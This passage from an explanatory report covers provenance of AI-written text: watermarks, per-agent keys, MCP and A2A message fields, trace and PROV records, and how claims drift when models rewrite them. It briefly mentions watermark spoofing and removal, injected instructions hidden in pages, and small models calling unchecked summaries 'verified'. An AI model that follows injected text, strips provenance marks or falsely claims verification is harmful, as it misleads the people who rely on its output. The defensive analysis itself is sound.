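OpenAI followed in October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and opens detection to researchers first. The system is named textGrain, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. It covers eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, while developers anywhere who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can opt in. Whether a model's output is marked may therefore depend on where the user is. OpenAI's tests show that editing can weaken the mark, Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

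The Australian Computer Society's Information Age reports that Google uses SynthID on most of its AI-generated text. It adds that Meta and Microsoft, whose Copilot watermarks its text, have also agreed to the EU's rules.

Many models remain outside these schemes. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where a provider can hardly force them to keep a watermark on. If such a model wrote the original page about the cement works, no company's detector would find a watermark. Attackers can also make text appear to carry someone else's watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list this attack, called spoofing, among the weaknesses that researchers are still studying.

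### What a hop does to a watermark

Suppose Model A comes from Google, Model B from Anthropic and Model C from OpenAI, and all three companies watermark their models' text. The summary then carries Google's watermark, the conclusions Anthropic's, and the report OpenAI's. Each company uses its own key and possibly its own method, so if someone tested the final report with all three detectors, normally only OpenAI's would give a positive result.

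The watermark therefore identifies the last model to write the text. It doesn't show where the claims came from, and earlier models' watermarks mostly disappear when their wording is replaced.

Unlike attached metadata, a watermark enters Model B's context window along with the summary, because the mark is in the tokens. But B has no key and can't recognise the pattern, so software would have to check the mark and give B the result as text, as with a manifest.

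Exact quotation is an exception. If Model C copies a long paragraph from B's conclusions word for word, nearly all of that paragraph keeps B's mark, because the scores depend only on the tokens and the key. C's mark would be very faint, since copying leaves C little choice of tokens. A report that mixes long quotations with new text could therefore contain usable marks from several models.

The wording and content of a translation can come from different sources. Suppose a person investigates the cement shortage, writes a report in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English. The English report carries Claude's watermark although the person supplied every claim. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark, like the marks on Claude's files, can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

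Longer chains make recovery even harder. Using a different watermark, Ameen, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Chainwash* that repeated rewriting by other models removes most detections.

Chang and Echizen (2025), in *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance*, propose a signed, time-stamped record of the content's history that each agent updates and embeds in the content it generates. An investigator could then recover earlier steps from the content alone. This would address the problem of the last writer, but every agent in the chain would have to take part.

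### A separate key for each agent

Anthropic's watermark doesn't identify a user, an organisation or a chat. If Models A, B and C were three agents running on Claude, the watermark couldn't distinguish their contributions. Nian and colleagues propose a method called Implicit Execution Tracing, which is meant to distinguish them by giving each agent its own key.

When an agent writes, software uses its key to make some tokens slightly more likely than others. The choice of favoured tokens also depends on the preceding text. Unlike SynthID-Text in its usual form, this changes the model's probabilities. An auditor with all the keys then works backwards:

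1. For every token j and every agent a, the auditor computes a score xⱼ(a), which measures how well the token fits that agent's key.
2. The auditor averages the scores over a sliding window of w tokens. Starting at position t, the average for agent a is F(t, a) = (1/w) × Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1.
3. At each position, the auditor subtracts the second-highest average from the highest. This margin, z(t), shows how clearly one agent leads.
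4. The auditor adds up the differences between the margin and its mean over the segment, z̄: C(t) = Σ (z(i) − z̄), from the start of the segment to t. If the largest absolute value of C(t) exceeds a set threshold, the auditor marks a change of writer there.
5. The auditor assigns each resulting segment to the agent that dominates it.

The margin is useful because a window that spans a handover contains words from two agents, so neither has a clear lead. Adding up the differences keeps the method from reacting to every chance fluctuation.

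Nian and colleagues tested this on conversations between four, five or six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. All the agents ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Across the nine settings, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini, asked to divide the text between the agents without any keys, assigned 19% to 32% correctly.

Implicit Execution Tracing has a smaller lead over other methods. A statistical method with no watermark, which compares passages with a typical profile of each agent, attributed 73% to 77% of tokens to the right agent. Two older watermarks, adapted to give each agent a key, got 74% to 84% right. Much of the benefit seems to come from using separate keys, and Implicit Execution Tracing adds 2 to 7 percentage points over the better of the two older watermarks. Its advantage is larger in recovering which agents wrote directly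 after which others, where it scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 to 0.83 for the method without a watermark.

The tests also cover some kinds of damage. Cutting off the last quarter of the text reduced accuracy by 0.6%, translating the text into French and back by 2.4%, translating it into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text by 5.6%. These losses are small, but an ordinary rewrite may cause larger ones, because the translations returned much of the original wording and the auditor already knew where each segment began and ended. Each score also depends on only one preceding token, so changing a word affects two scores, compared with five for SynthID-Text. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases the signal.

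The best window was 64 tokens long, or a few sentences. With 16 tokens, accuracy fell to about 81%, and with 256 it fell to between 64% and 77% in two runs. An agent that contributes one short sentence would therefore be hard to identify. The mark did not significantly change accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems. However, the tests used only 100 problems of each type, so they could have missed a loss of a few points.

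The method needs the agents to cooperate honestly and a trusted auditor to hold a registry of their keys and tokenizers (the programs that split their text into tokens). Extra keys in the registry do little harm. With 12 keys for four active agents, accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Missing keys are more of a problem because the formulas always select the best-scoring agent in the registry. Unless the auditor also sets a minimum score, a passage from an unregistered agent will be attributed to an agent that didn't write it. Nian and colleagues don't address forged or deliberately removed marks. Anyone who stole the registry could write text with any registered agent's mark.

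The method reconstructs the order of writers in the final text, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked or read each other's messages. It suits a transcript or a report that joins the agents' passages, but not a report that Model C has rewritten throughout. Even where the passages survive, knowing who wrote them explains only part of a failure. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs with the agents' names removed, a model given the recovered names regained only part of its ability to identify the agent at fault.

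### Finding a marked passage in a long document

People often paste a few paragraphs from a chatbot into a document they otherwise wrote themselves. A detector that scores the whole document then averages a little marked text with a lot of unmarked text. Under the earlier formula, Z halves if the document grows to four times its length while the number of marked tokens stays the same.

TextSeal avoids much of this loss by searching for the marked passages. Its marking rule differs from SynthID-Text's. For each possible next token, a key and the preceding tokens produce a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. To keep the output varied, it switches at random between two keys. These keys don't identify agents, so TextSeal can find marked passages but can't separate one agent's work from another's.

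To locate a passage, the detector scores overlapping windows of many sizes, starting at 50 tokens and doubling each time. It gives more weight to tokens where a small auxiliary model indicates that the writer had a real choice. A 12,000-token document contains nearly 1,000 such windows, so at a 1% threshold about ten would look marked by chance. The detector therefore requires stronger evidence from each window. It also tests the whole document, in case the marked text is spread throughout.

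Sander and colleagues inserted a 400-token marked answer into Wikipedia text. Tests on the whole document stopped reaching the 1% significance level once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. TextSeal still found the answer in 12,000 tokens, with less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of such a result by chance, even though only 3.3% of the document was marked. However, Sander and colleagues had generated the answer with settings that strengthen the signal, so ordinary passages may have to be longer. (TextSeal's mark can also leave a trace in models trained on marked text.)

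Marked text is much harder to find when it is split up. In an 8,000-token document, TextSeal could still detect the 400 tokens when they were in two or three pieces. With five pieces of about 80 tokens each, the evidence from each piece was too weak to remain significant after the correction for the number of windows. A person who copied one long section of Model C's report into their own would probably leave enough marked text for TextSeal to detect, but someone who took a sentence here and there probably wouldn't.

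## What agents' messages and run records carry

The software that passes text between models handles every request and reply, so it is well placed to record what a model had read and who asked it to write, which a watermark can't show. Two open protocols define the format of these messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month.

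### A tool result, field by field

In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client (the program that runs the model) calls them. Suppose Model A sits behind a server as a tool that summarises web pages, and Model B's client calls it with the address of the cement page. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, which remains current until Model Context Protocol releases the next one in March 2027, the reply can have these fields:

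| Field | In the example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | 7 | Which request this answers |
| `resultType` | "complete" | Whether the server has finished |
| `content` | The text of the summary | The wording itself |
| `annotations` | "assistant", 0.9 | The intended reader and the importance of the text |
| `structuredContent` | The summary as labelled data | Whatever the server's developer chose to include |
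| `isError` | false | Whether the tool failed |
| `_meta` | "page-tools", version 2.1 | The name and version the server gives for itself |

Every successful MCP reply must include the `id` and the `resultType`. Servers should also give their name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that MCP doesn't verify these and that developers shouldn't rely on them for security decisions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) notes that two servers may use the same name.

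B cannot tell from the standard fields that a model wrote the summary. The reply would have the same fields if the tool had read a thermometer instead. The annotations don't record authorship either. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) defines only three: the intended audience, the importance on a scale from 0 to 1, and the time of the last change. The audience can be "user" or "assistant", but this refers to the intended reader, not the writer.

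A developer could still record authorship in the reply. The `_meta` field accepts custom keys, so A's server could add one that names the model and the web page. But ready-made clients ignore keys they don't know, and B would see the key only if its client copied it into the context window. The `structuredContent` field is more promising. The server's developer can define an output format with entries such as "written_by" and "source_page", and MCP recommends that servers repeat structured data as ordinary text, which makes B more likely to read it.

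The server can also return a link to the original page alongside the summary. Of the standard fields, this link comes closest to a record of content authorship, because B's client could fetch the page and check it. But no standard field states how the page relates to the summary, so it might be the source or just further reading.

MCP does identify the model in one feature, sampling, where a server asks the client's model to write something and the result includes a `model` field with that model's name. Even this field can mislead, because Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) recommends that a person review the response before the client sends it. The person may edit the text, and the field would still name the model as its source. The project deprecated sampling in July 2026 and advised developers to connect directly to model providers instead. The feature stays in the specification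 for at least another year, but new software shouldn't adopt it.

Sampling messages have only two roles, "user" and "assistant", so a message's role does little to identify its author. Tool results go under "user". A summary that Model A wrote would therefore reach the next model under the same role as a person's instructions, although in a separate block marked as a tool result.

### An agent's message, field by field

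A2A is for agents that may belong to different companies. Suppose B's agent now asks A's agent for the summary as one independent service to another. Docs.rs' *Struct Message*, the documentation of a software library for A2A, lists eight fields in a message:

| Field | Required? | In A's reply |
|---|---|---|
| `messageId` | Yes | A unique identifier that the sender generates |
| `role` | Yes | "agent" |
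| `parts` | Yes | The summary |
| `contextId` | No | The conversation this belongs to |
| `taskId` | No | The job this belongs to |
| `referenceTaskIds` | No, may be empty | Earlier jobs that bear on this one |
| `metadata` | No | Any further data |
| `extensions` | No, may be empty | Addresses of the extensions in use |

Some services are stricter. Google Cloud's *Message*, which documents a very similar format, requires the server to include a `contextId` in every message it sends but makes it optional for the client.

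The `role` field shows which side of an exchange sent a message, not whether a person or a machine wrote it. In version 1.0 of A2A, according to Docs.rs' *ra2a 0.10.1*, "user" means the client and "agent" means the service that answers it. When B's agent asks for the summary, B is the client, so its machine-written request has the role "user". The answer would have the role "agent" whether it came from a model, an ordinary program or a person typing. A crawler's operator who kept only the "user" messages to collect human writing would collect a good deal of model output.

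The `referenceTaskIds` field could help an auditor trace content. If C's agent asks for a table to go with the report, its request can refer to the job that produced B's conclusions. But the reference identifies a job, not a text or a claim, and is useful only to someone with access to that job's records.

The `metadata` field could hold a full record of provenance, but two companies would first have to agree on a format, for instance by publishing an extension that both support. Otherwise, company B's software would have no instructions for reading even a perfect list of sources from company A's agent.

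### Signed identities and forwarded text

Both protocols can work with verified identities. In A2A, each agent has an Agent Card, a public description of what it can do and how to reach it, which its operator can sign. A valid signature shows that the key holder approved the description. MCP has an authorisation framework for connections over the web, where the client presents credentials with its requests. Since July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must keep credentials from each issuing authority separate and must not reuse them with another. The server's web certificate confirms its domain name to the client.

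Authenticating a message's sender does not establish who wrote the text in it. Suppose C receives a message from B's company over a verified connection. The message contains two sentences by B, a paragraph that B copied from A's summary, and a line that A had copied from the web page. The text has three authors, but C's software has verified only that B's company sent it, and would get the same result if B had written all of it or none of it.

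In a more thorough system, each agent would sign its own output. B would then forward A's paragraph with A's signature, and C could check both. As with a C2PA manifest in text, this works only if B copies the paragraph exactly. If B rewrites it, B's signature covers the new wording but doesn't show that A supplied the claim.

Verified identities are more useful for identifying who took an action. If an agent deletes a file, its credentials can show which account authorised the request. They don't show whether the account's owner asked for the deletion or the agent was following a sentence in a web page, because the request would carry the same valid credentials either way. A Model Context Protocol post on tool annotations explains that models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a page, an email or a calendar entry.

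### Pending proposals for annotations

MCP already lets servers describe their tools with four hints. The most relevant to provenance is `openWorldHint`, which indicates that a tool deals with outside systems and may bring back untrusted content. The hint describes the tool rather than a particular result, so it would have the same value for Model A's page summariser whether the page was a government register or an unchecked post by another model.

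SEP-1913, a proposal by developers at GitHub and OpenAI, would add annotations to the results themselves. A note in the history of a related proposal, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), lists hints for sensitive data, private data, content from the open world and malicious activity, and a field called `attribution`. A server could annotate each item separately, so one search hit could have different markings from the next. Under SEP-1913's rules for passing annotations on, a marking that enters an agent's session stays there, and attributions accumulate. None of the listed fields is specifically for machine authorship, though `attribution` could perhaps hold it.

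SEP-1913 was still a draft when Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it in 2026, and the charter leaves open whether to annotate tool responses at all. Under MCP's new release schedule, a proposal normally has to be final two and a half months before a release, which would mean mid-January for the March 2027 version. The changes MCP has listed so far for that version include restoring the `_meta` field, the most likely place for provenance information, to several types of message. The July revision had accidentally dropped it.

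The main objection to annotations is that servers can supply false ones. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked during the original discussion what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. The objection has some force for a hint such as "this tool changes nothing", since a malicious server gains by setting it falsely. A flag meaning "a model wrote this" is less vulnerable because few servers would benefit from labelling human text as machine-made, so a client could usually rely on the flag when it was present. The flag's absence would not indicate whether a model wrote the text, because a dishonest server, or one whose developer had never heard of the flag, would leave it out.

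It is unclear whether anyone would use the flag. In March 2026 the MCP project reported that many servers had no annotations and that no client showed annotations to users when asking for approval. The project now wants each new proposal to specify what a client would do differently. If text carried a machine-authorship flag, B's client could look for the original source before B relied on the text, or at least add a line to B's context.

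### How trace identifiers link calls

A message covers one step. To follow a job through several services, engineers use trace identifiers, and since July 2026 MCP has documented how to include them. They come from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and they go into the `_meta` field under the key `traceparent`. The value in MCP's own example is:

00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

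The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string identifies the whole trace, the shorter one identifies the operation that made this call, and the last two digits indicate, among other things, whether the caller recorded the trace. Suppose the person's software calls the three models in turn:

1. The software generates a random trace identifier and logs the job as an operation, which OpenTelemetry calls a span.
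2. It calls Model A's server and includes the trace identifier and the identifier of its own span.
3. The server logs its work as a new span with the same trace identifier, and notes the caller's span as the parent. If it calls another service, it passes on the trace identifier with its own span identifier.
4. The software calls B and C in the same way.
5. An auditor later collects every span with that trace identifier and connects each one to its parent.

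The auditor gets a tree with the job at the top and one branch for each model. It shows which service called which, in what order and for how long. It doesn't show that model B read model A's summary, and it would look the same if the software had discarded the summary and given B a different text. The spans can serve as a record of content only if they also store the inputs and outputs, or at least hashes of them.

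Explicit identifiers like these are more important in MCP now that the July version has removed sessions. Each request stands alone, and a server must not assume that two requests over one connection belong to the same conversation. But trace identifiers remain optional, and many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is enough for finding slow servers, but it may not include the run an auditor needs.

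### The cement report as a graph

W3C's PROV standard supplies the links that a call tree lacks, because it records what each step used and what it generated. The cement example has four activities:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Web page | Summary | Model A |
| Drawing conclusions | Summary | Conclusions | Model B |
| Writing up | Conclusions | Report | Model C |
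| Publishing | Report | Published report | The person |

The texts and prompts are entities, and each of the first three activities used one prompt. In the graph, each entity and each activity has its own box. An arrow runs from every activity to the entities it used, and from every entity to the activity that generated it, so the arrows point back in time. The graph also connects each activity to the agent responsible for it, and the three models to the person they acted for.

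Suppose the person learns that the cement works never closed and wants to know which outputs depend on A's summary. A program can answer by following the arrows backwards:

1. It finds the activities that used the summary. There is one, drawing conclusions.
2. It finds what that activity generated, which is B's conclusions, and adds this to the answer.
3. It repeats both steps for each new entity. The conclusions lead to the report, and the report leads to the published report.
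4. It stops when it finds nothing new.

The answer is the conclusions, the report and the published report. The copy in the training data is missing because the crawler's operator made it, and the person's graph doesn't record that activity.

This method finds everything that could depend on the summary, which may include things that don't. If B had also written a note on timber prices in the same activity, using a different source, the program would list the note too. PROV has a separate relation for derivation that would exclude the note, but someone or something has to judge what B actually drew on. The program also misses any influence that nobody recorded, for example if the person read the summary and told a colleague about the closure by phone.

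The size of an activity also matters. If the software records B's whole working day as one activity, every text B wrote that day appears to depend on everything B read, including pages it opened afterwards. Recording each model call as a separate activity shows much more precisely what each text depends on. IETF's *vCon Generation Provenance* (2026), a draft extension to a format for storing conversations, defines a record that describes a single model call and attaches to the text that the call produced. A complementary draft covers an agent's entire run, including its tool calls, results and reasoning.

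### PROV-AGENT at Oak Ridge

PROV-AGENT, software by Souza and colleagues, is meant to build such graphs automatically. It extends W3C's PROV standard with types for AI work. An AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, tool runs and model calls are activities, and prompts, responses and model descriptions are entities. When a model call informs a tool run, the graph records that link. The graph attributes each response to the agent, so an investigator has to look at the model call to find out which model wrote it. The graph can also link the wider project to a person or organisation, which may help establish whom the agent acted for.

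The design takes its vocabulary of tools, prompts and servers from MCP and also uses MCP to collect the data. When an MCP server starts, the software creates a record of the agent with an identifier and a name. Once a developer adds one line of code above each tool, the software stores the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. This is easy because MCP tools have clearly defined inputs and outputs. A separate wrapper goes around the language model. If a developer forgets the line of code or the wrapper, the corresponding part of the graph will be missing.

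Souza and colleagues applied PROV-AGENT to the 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge. Its sensor software runs near the printer, its physics simulations on a supercomputer, and its language model, GPT-4o, in the cloud. For each layer of metal, the simulation predicts the effects of several possible settings and a program scores them. The agent sends the scores to GPT-4o, chooses a setting and keeps the decision as input for the next layer. The graph connects these steps, so an engineer can start from a faulty layer and find the prompt, the scores and the sensor data behind it.

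A dependency query shows the engineer which layers an error could have reached, but not which ones it damaged. Prints can have thousands of layers, and in a 1,000-layer print, a query about the decision at layer 12 would return all 988 later layers.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and it shows only that the method can work, not how well. They demonstrate queries on one workflow that was still under development, with the live connection between the sensors and the simulation unfinished. The first version recorded the agent's identifier and name but not the versions of its tools. Users can also question the database in everyday language through another agent, but an auditor who needs certainty should run the query directly, because that agent's answer would add another AI step between the records and the auditor.

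### What the research covers

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what language-model agents do. It distinguishes execution provenance, which covers everything that happened in a run and what influenced what, from evidence tracing, which covers only which evidence supports, contradicts or contributed content to a claim. For example, an execution record would correctly link B's conclusion that cement has been scarce since 2019 to A's summary. But the closure of one cement works doesn't establish a shortage, so the summary influenced the conclusion without supporting it. An auditor who mistook the link for evidential support would approve a bad inference.

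Wang and colleagues compared the survey's catalogue of benchmarks and datasets with the abilities a complete provenance system would need, such as supporting claims with evidence, tracking the history of memories and recovering from failures. No benchmark in the catalogue tests the whole chain. One system could therefore score well at matching claims to sources, and another at logging tool calls, without anyone having measured whether either can follow the cement claim from the web page to the published report.

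They also found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. An employee with the right password can change an ordinary log file. One common defence is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. The log's owner could still recalculate the whole chain, so somebody outside the company has to keep a recent hash for comparison.

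The Agentic AI Foundation describes cMCP, a newer open-source program that stands between an agent and its tools. Inside protected hardware, it checks each call against a written policy and produces a signed record that anyone can verify. The foundation acknowledges that an auditor still has to trust some parties, though fewer than without cMCP.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed relevant systems, because they started from 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions, and that nobody outside their team checked their ratings. Seventeen of the 71 works hadn't been peer reviewed. These cluster in monitoring and run-time control, where the survey reports its sharpest gaps. The finding about benchmarks is fairly solid for the works in the catalogue, but a suitable test could exist elsewhere.

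### Gaps between organisations and after redaction

Run records work best inside one organisation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools, which it calls opaque execution. Companies have good reasons to want this, including protecting trade secrets and customers' privacy. But if an outside company runs Model A, the person's records contain only the request and the summary, while the web page the summary is based on appears only in the company's log. The person can still find everything that depends on the summary, but can't trace the summary back to its source.

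A shared trace identifier helps only if the company kept its records and agrees to open them. A company may discard incoming identifiers and start a new trace, often for security reasons. A hash of the summary could reconnect the two sets of records at the handover if both sides computed it before any program changed the text.

The two sides' records can also conflict. In MCP's sampling feature, the server may request a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), and the client may change or ignore it without telling the server. The server's log would then contain instructions that the model never received. An auditor with only that log would get action authorship wrong, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

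Prompts and tool results often contain personal data that a company has to delete, but careful redaction can limit the damage to the record. If the company deletes the text of A's summary but keeps the entity and its links, the dependency query still works, though nobody can read the summary. If it deletes the entity as well, the path between the web page and the report is broken, and a program following the links will stop at the gap. If the company keeps a hash of the deleted text, it can later check whether a surviving copy matches. For a short text such as a name or a phone number, though, someone could recover the original by hashing every likely value until one matched.

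### Saved memories

Many agents save notes that they use in later runs. Suppose B's agent finishes the cement job and saves the sentence "Cement has been scarce in the region since 2019." Three weeks later, the person asks it for advice on the cost of a garage. The agent retrieves the note and recommends ordering cement early. The new job has a new trace identifier, and its record correctly shows that the agent read a note from memory. Unless the note has its own record, readers can't trace the claim any further, and it appears to come from the agent itself.

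Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an agent to act even though it isn't evidence for anything. They treat the lineage of an agent-written memory, meaning where it came from, as a separate question from how the memory system stores and retrieves it. To make that lineage traceable, the software has to record it when the agent writes the memory. It could give the memory an identifier and store the identifier of the run, the texts the agent had used and whether anyone had checked the claim. Adding this information later is much harder because the memory itself doesn't contain it.

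Memory systems may also overwrite a note when an agent updates it. If the garage advice came from the old version, the record of that job now points to a note with different content. PROV avoids this by treating each version as a new entity derived from the one before. When an agent combines five notes into one to save space, the combined note should likewise link to all five. Otherwise, the person who discovers that the works never closed won't be able to find the memories that have to be deleted.

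### Text that leaves the system

Run records stay on the server when someone pastes the text elsewhere. A visible reference in the text, such as a record number at the end of a paragraph, could lead a reader back to them if everyone who copied the paragraph kept the reference.

Models would have to copy the number too, and MCP already relies on them to do something similar. A server that manages a shopping cart can return an identifier for the cart that the model must include in each later call. If the model gets the identifier wrong, the server returns an error and the model can try again. Nothing checks a record number this way, so if Model C leaves it out of the report, no program returns an error and the text reads just as well without it.

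## What happens to claims and labels when models rewrite and merge text

Once text leaves the system that logged it, the record of its source survives only if every later model copies it. A model that rewrites the text may drop the record, or it may change the claim, so that a previously accurate record is attached to a statement the source never made. Zijia Cao and Hanqing Dou measured both problems in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

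### Five rewrites of an unsupported claim

Cao and Dou took their claims from FEVER, a dataset for testing fact-checking against Wikipedia, and used only those that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim went through five stages, and at each stage a model with no memory of the earlier ones had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. None of the models received new evidence, so they could not verify anything.

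The five models were Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, all small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Cao and Dou ran a one-model chain for each, in which that model wrote all five summaries. In the mixed chain, each model wrote one summary, always in the order above.

Every chain ran in two versions. In the text-only version, a model received just the previous summary. In the other, it received a structured record of the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the record in the same format.

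To compare each result with the original claim, Cao and Dou used another model that estimates whether one text implies another. They ran it in both directions. If the original is "The cement works closed in 2019" and the summary is "The cement works closed in 2019 after a fire", the summary implies the original but not the reverse, so it counts as expanded. If each implies the other, they count as equivalent. A summary could also lose part of the claim, contradict it, or lose it altogether. The table gives the percentage of summaries equivalent to the original claim:

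| Stage | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed, text only | Mixed, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.73 | 98.07 | 93.53 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 68.91 | 97.25 | 90.33 | 100.00 |
| 3 | 65.84 | 97.13 | 79.27 | 100.00 |
| 4 | 63.99 | 96.97 | 41.60 | 95.80 |
| 5 | 62.67 | 96.95 | 31.33 | 95.73 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because Cao and Dou tuned the comparison on only 145 examples, which an AI judge labelled and a person corrected. The gap between the versions with and without a record is far too large for the limited tuning data to explain.

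The number of rewrites alone doesn't predict the damage. In the one-model chains, a quarter of the claims changed at the first rewrite, and the next four together changed another 12%. If every stage had done as much damage as the first, 23% of claims would have been intact at the end. In the mixed chain, more than half of the total loss came at stage four, where Mistral did the rewriting. Because the order of the models never varied, the results can't show whether Mistral was unusually error-prone or whether the earlier rewrites had made the text harder to rewrite accurately.

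By the end of the text-only mixed chain, 29% of summaries had added something to the claim and 21% contradicted it. Nobody knew whether the original claims were true, so the contradictions had no more support than the claims. On average, 59% of the pieces of information in a final summary had no basis in the original claim or the evidence. The instruction to write a "verified" summary may have encouraged some of this, since a model can write as if it had checked a claim even when it had nothing to check.

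### How much of the record survives

For the chains with a structured record, Cao and Dou also report a preservation rate, the share of outputs that are in the right format, include the claim, and have the expected support status, source, evidence and history for that stage. In the one-model chains, the rates at the five stages were 90.51%, 84.32%, 91.92%, 93.57% and 91.45%.

These figures describe each stage separately. The 91.45% at stage five is the share of outputs that passed at that stage, including some whose records had failed earlier. To estimate how many records passed all five times, one can multiply the rates:

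0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145 ≈ 0.60

About 60% of records would get through the whole chain intact. This assumes that failures at different stages are independent and that no software restores a damaged record from a copy kept elsewhere.

The product of 60% may be too low because it assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. If the same chains kept failing, as many as 84% (the lowest of the five rates) could have passed every time. If no chain failed more than once, about 52% would have passed every time, which is 100% minus all five failure rates. The averages also combine five different models. In the mixed chain, Mistral preserved 64.60% of records and the other four models preserved at least 99.67%. If the models behaved the same way in their one-model chains, nearly all the failures would be in Mistral's, and about 82% of all records would survive.

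The mixed chain also casts doubt on the assumption about outside copies. Mistral's rate was 64.60%, but Granite, which came next, scored 99.93%, even though it couldn't have recovered information that Mistral had deleted. Either the software gave Granite a fresh copy of the record, in which case losses don't build up, or Granite accurately copied damaged records and passed because the test compares a model's output with its input. In the second case, only about 64% of the records stayed intact throughout the mixed chain, despite the near-perfect score at the end.

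Developers can have software store the record and reattach it after every stage, so that the model only has to return the claim. When each message contains one claim, as in this experiment, the software can always match the record to its claim.

### Did the record protect the claims?

The structured version differed from the text-only version in more than showing where claims came from, so the comparison doesn't show that this information made the models handle claims more carefully. The structured version also gave the model the claim in a separate field and asked for a claim in return, which encourages copying. The history might also have included earlier wording.

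The results look a lot like copying. Cao and Dou measured the distance in meaning between each output and the original claim, where 0 means no difference. At the last stage of the one-model chains, the average distance was 0.104 for text alone and 0.006 with the record. In the first three stages of the mixed chain with the record, it was 0.000. A useful further test would be to give the models a claim field without provenance. If the claims survived equally well, the format would explain the result, rather than the provenance.

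An agent that has to pass on a list of findings should use a format that encourages exact copying, whichever explanation is right. But Model C in the cement example has to turn B's conclusions into readable prose, and the experiment doesn't show whether a record would stop C from changing the claims. Larger models might do better than these did, with or without a record.

### When later models correct earlier ones

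Rewriting can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

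These models had advantages over Cao and Dou's. They were larger, and they saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The topics were also well known, so a model could correct an error using what it had learned in training. Cao and Dou's models started with obscure claims that nobody could confirm, and any change counted against them.

The improvement came with a slight drop in the answers' average factual accuracy, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one model to the next. Of these transitions, 35% were corrections, 19% weakened a false claim, 21% left the error as it was, and 7% made it worse. In another 11%, the next model deleted the claim, and in 4% it distorted or removed something that had been correct.

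Part of the headline improvement may come from the choice of models. In the main test, Llama's average score matched the third-position average to six decimal places, which suggests that Llama always wrote last. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. The first answers in the main test, apparently all by GPT-5.3, averaged about 0.42, so GPT-5.3 does seem to have benefited from seeing other models' answers, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

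Corrections help readers but can make provenance records wrong. Suppose Model B learned in training that the cement works closed in 2018, and it changes the date without flagging the change. If the software copies the old record onto the new claim, the record will cite a web page that gives a different year. The claim needs a new record that names B as the source of the date, but the software can create one only if it detects the change.

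### Labels that cover everything a model read

When a model merges many sources into one answer, it isn't obvious which of their records belong with the new text. The safest choice is to attach all of them. Software can do this with information-flow labels, which are tags on data that it passes on to everything computed from that data. Security engineers use these labels to stop secrets from leaking and to keep untrusted data from controlling a program. The labels are kept outside the model, so the model can't omit them.

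In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe one kind of label that suits authorship well. It lists everyone who could have written to a piece of data. To combine two pieces, the software merges their lists:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

In the cement example, the web page would start with the label {unknown}. The summary would get {unknown, A}, the conclusions {unknown, A, B} and the report {unknown, A, B, C}. A watermark on the report would identify only Model C, because rewriting destroys the earlier marks. The report's label would still show that an unidentified author contributed.

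But the label only grows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, warns of "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label. It says that when a model combines data from several sources, developers can currently only assume that the output needs all the sources' labels.

A short calculation shows how fast a yes-or-no label becomes useless. Suppose 10% of sources are machine-written, and software tags an answer if at least one of its sources is. An answer that draws on n independent sources avoids the tag only if all n are human-written, so the probability of a tag is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

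| Number of sources | Probability of a tag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
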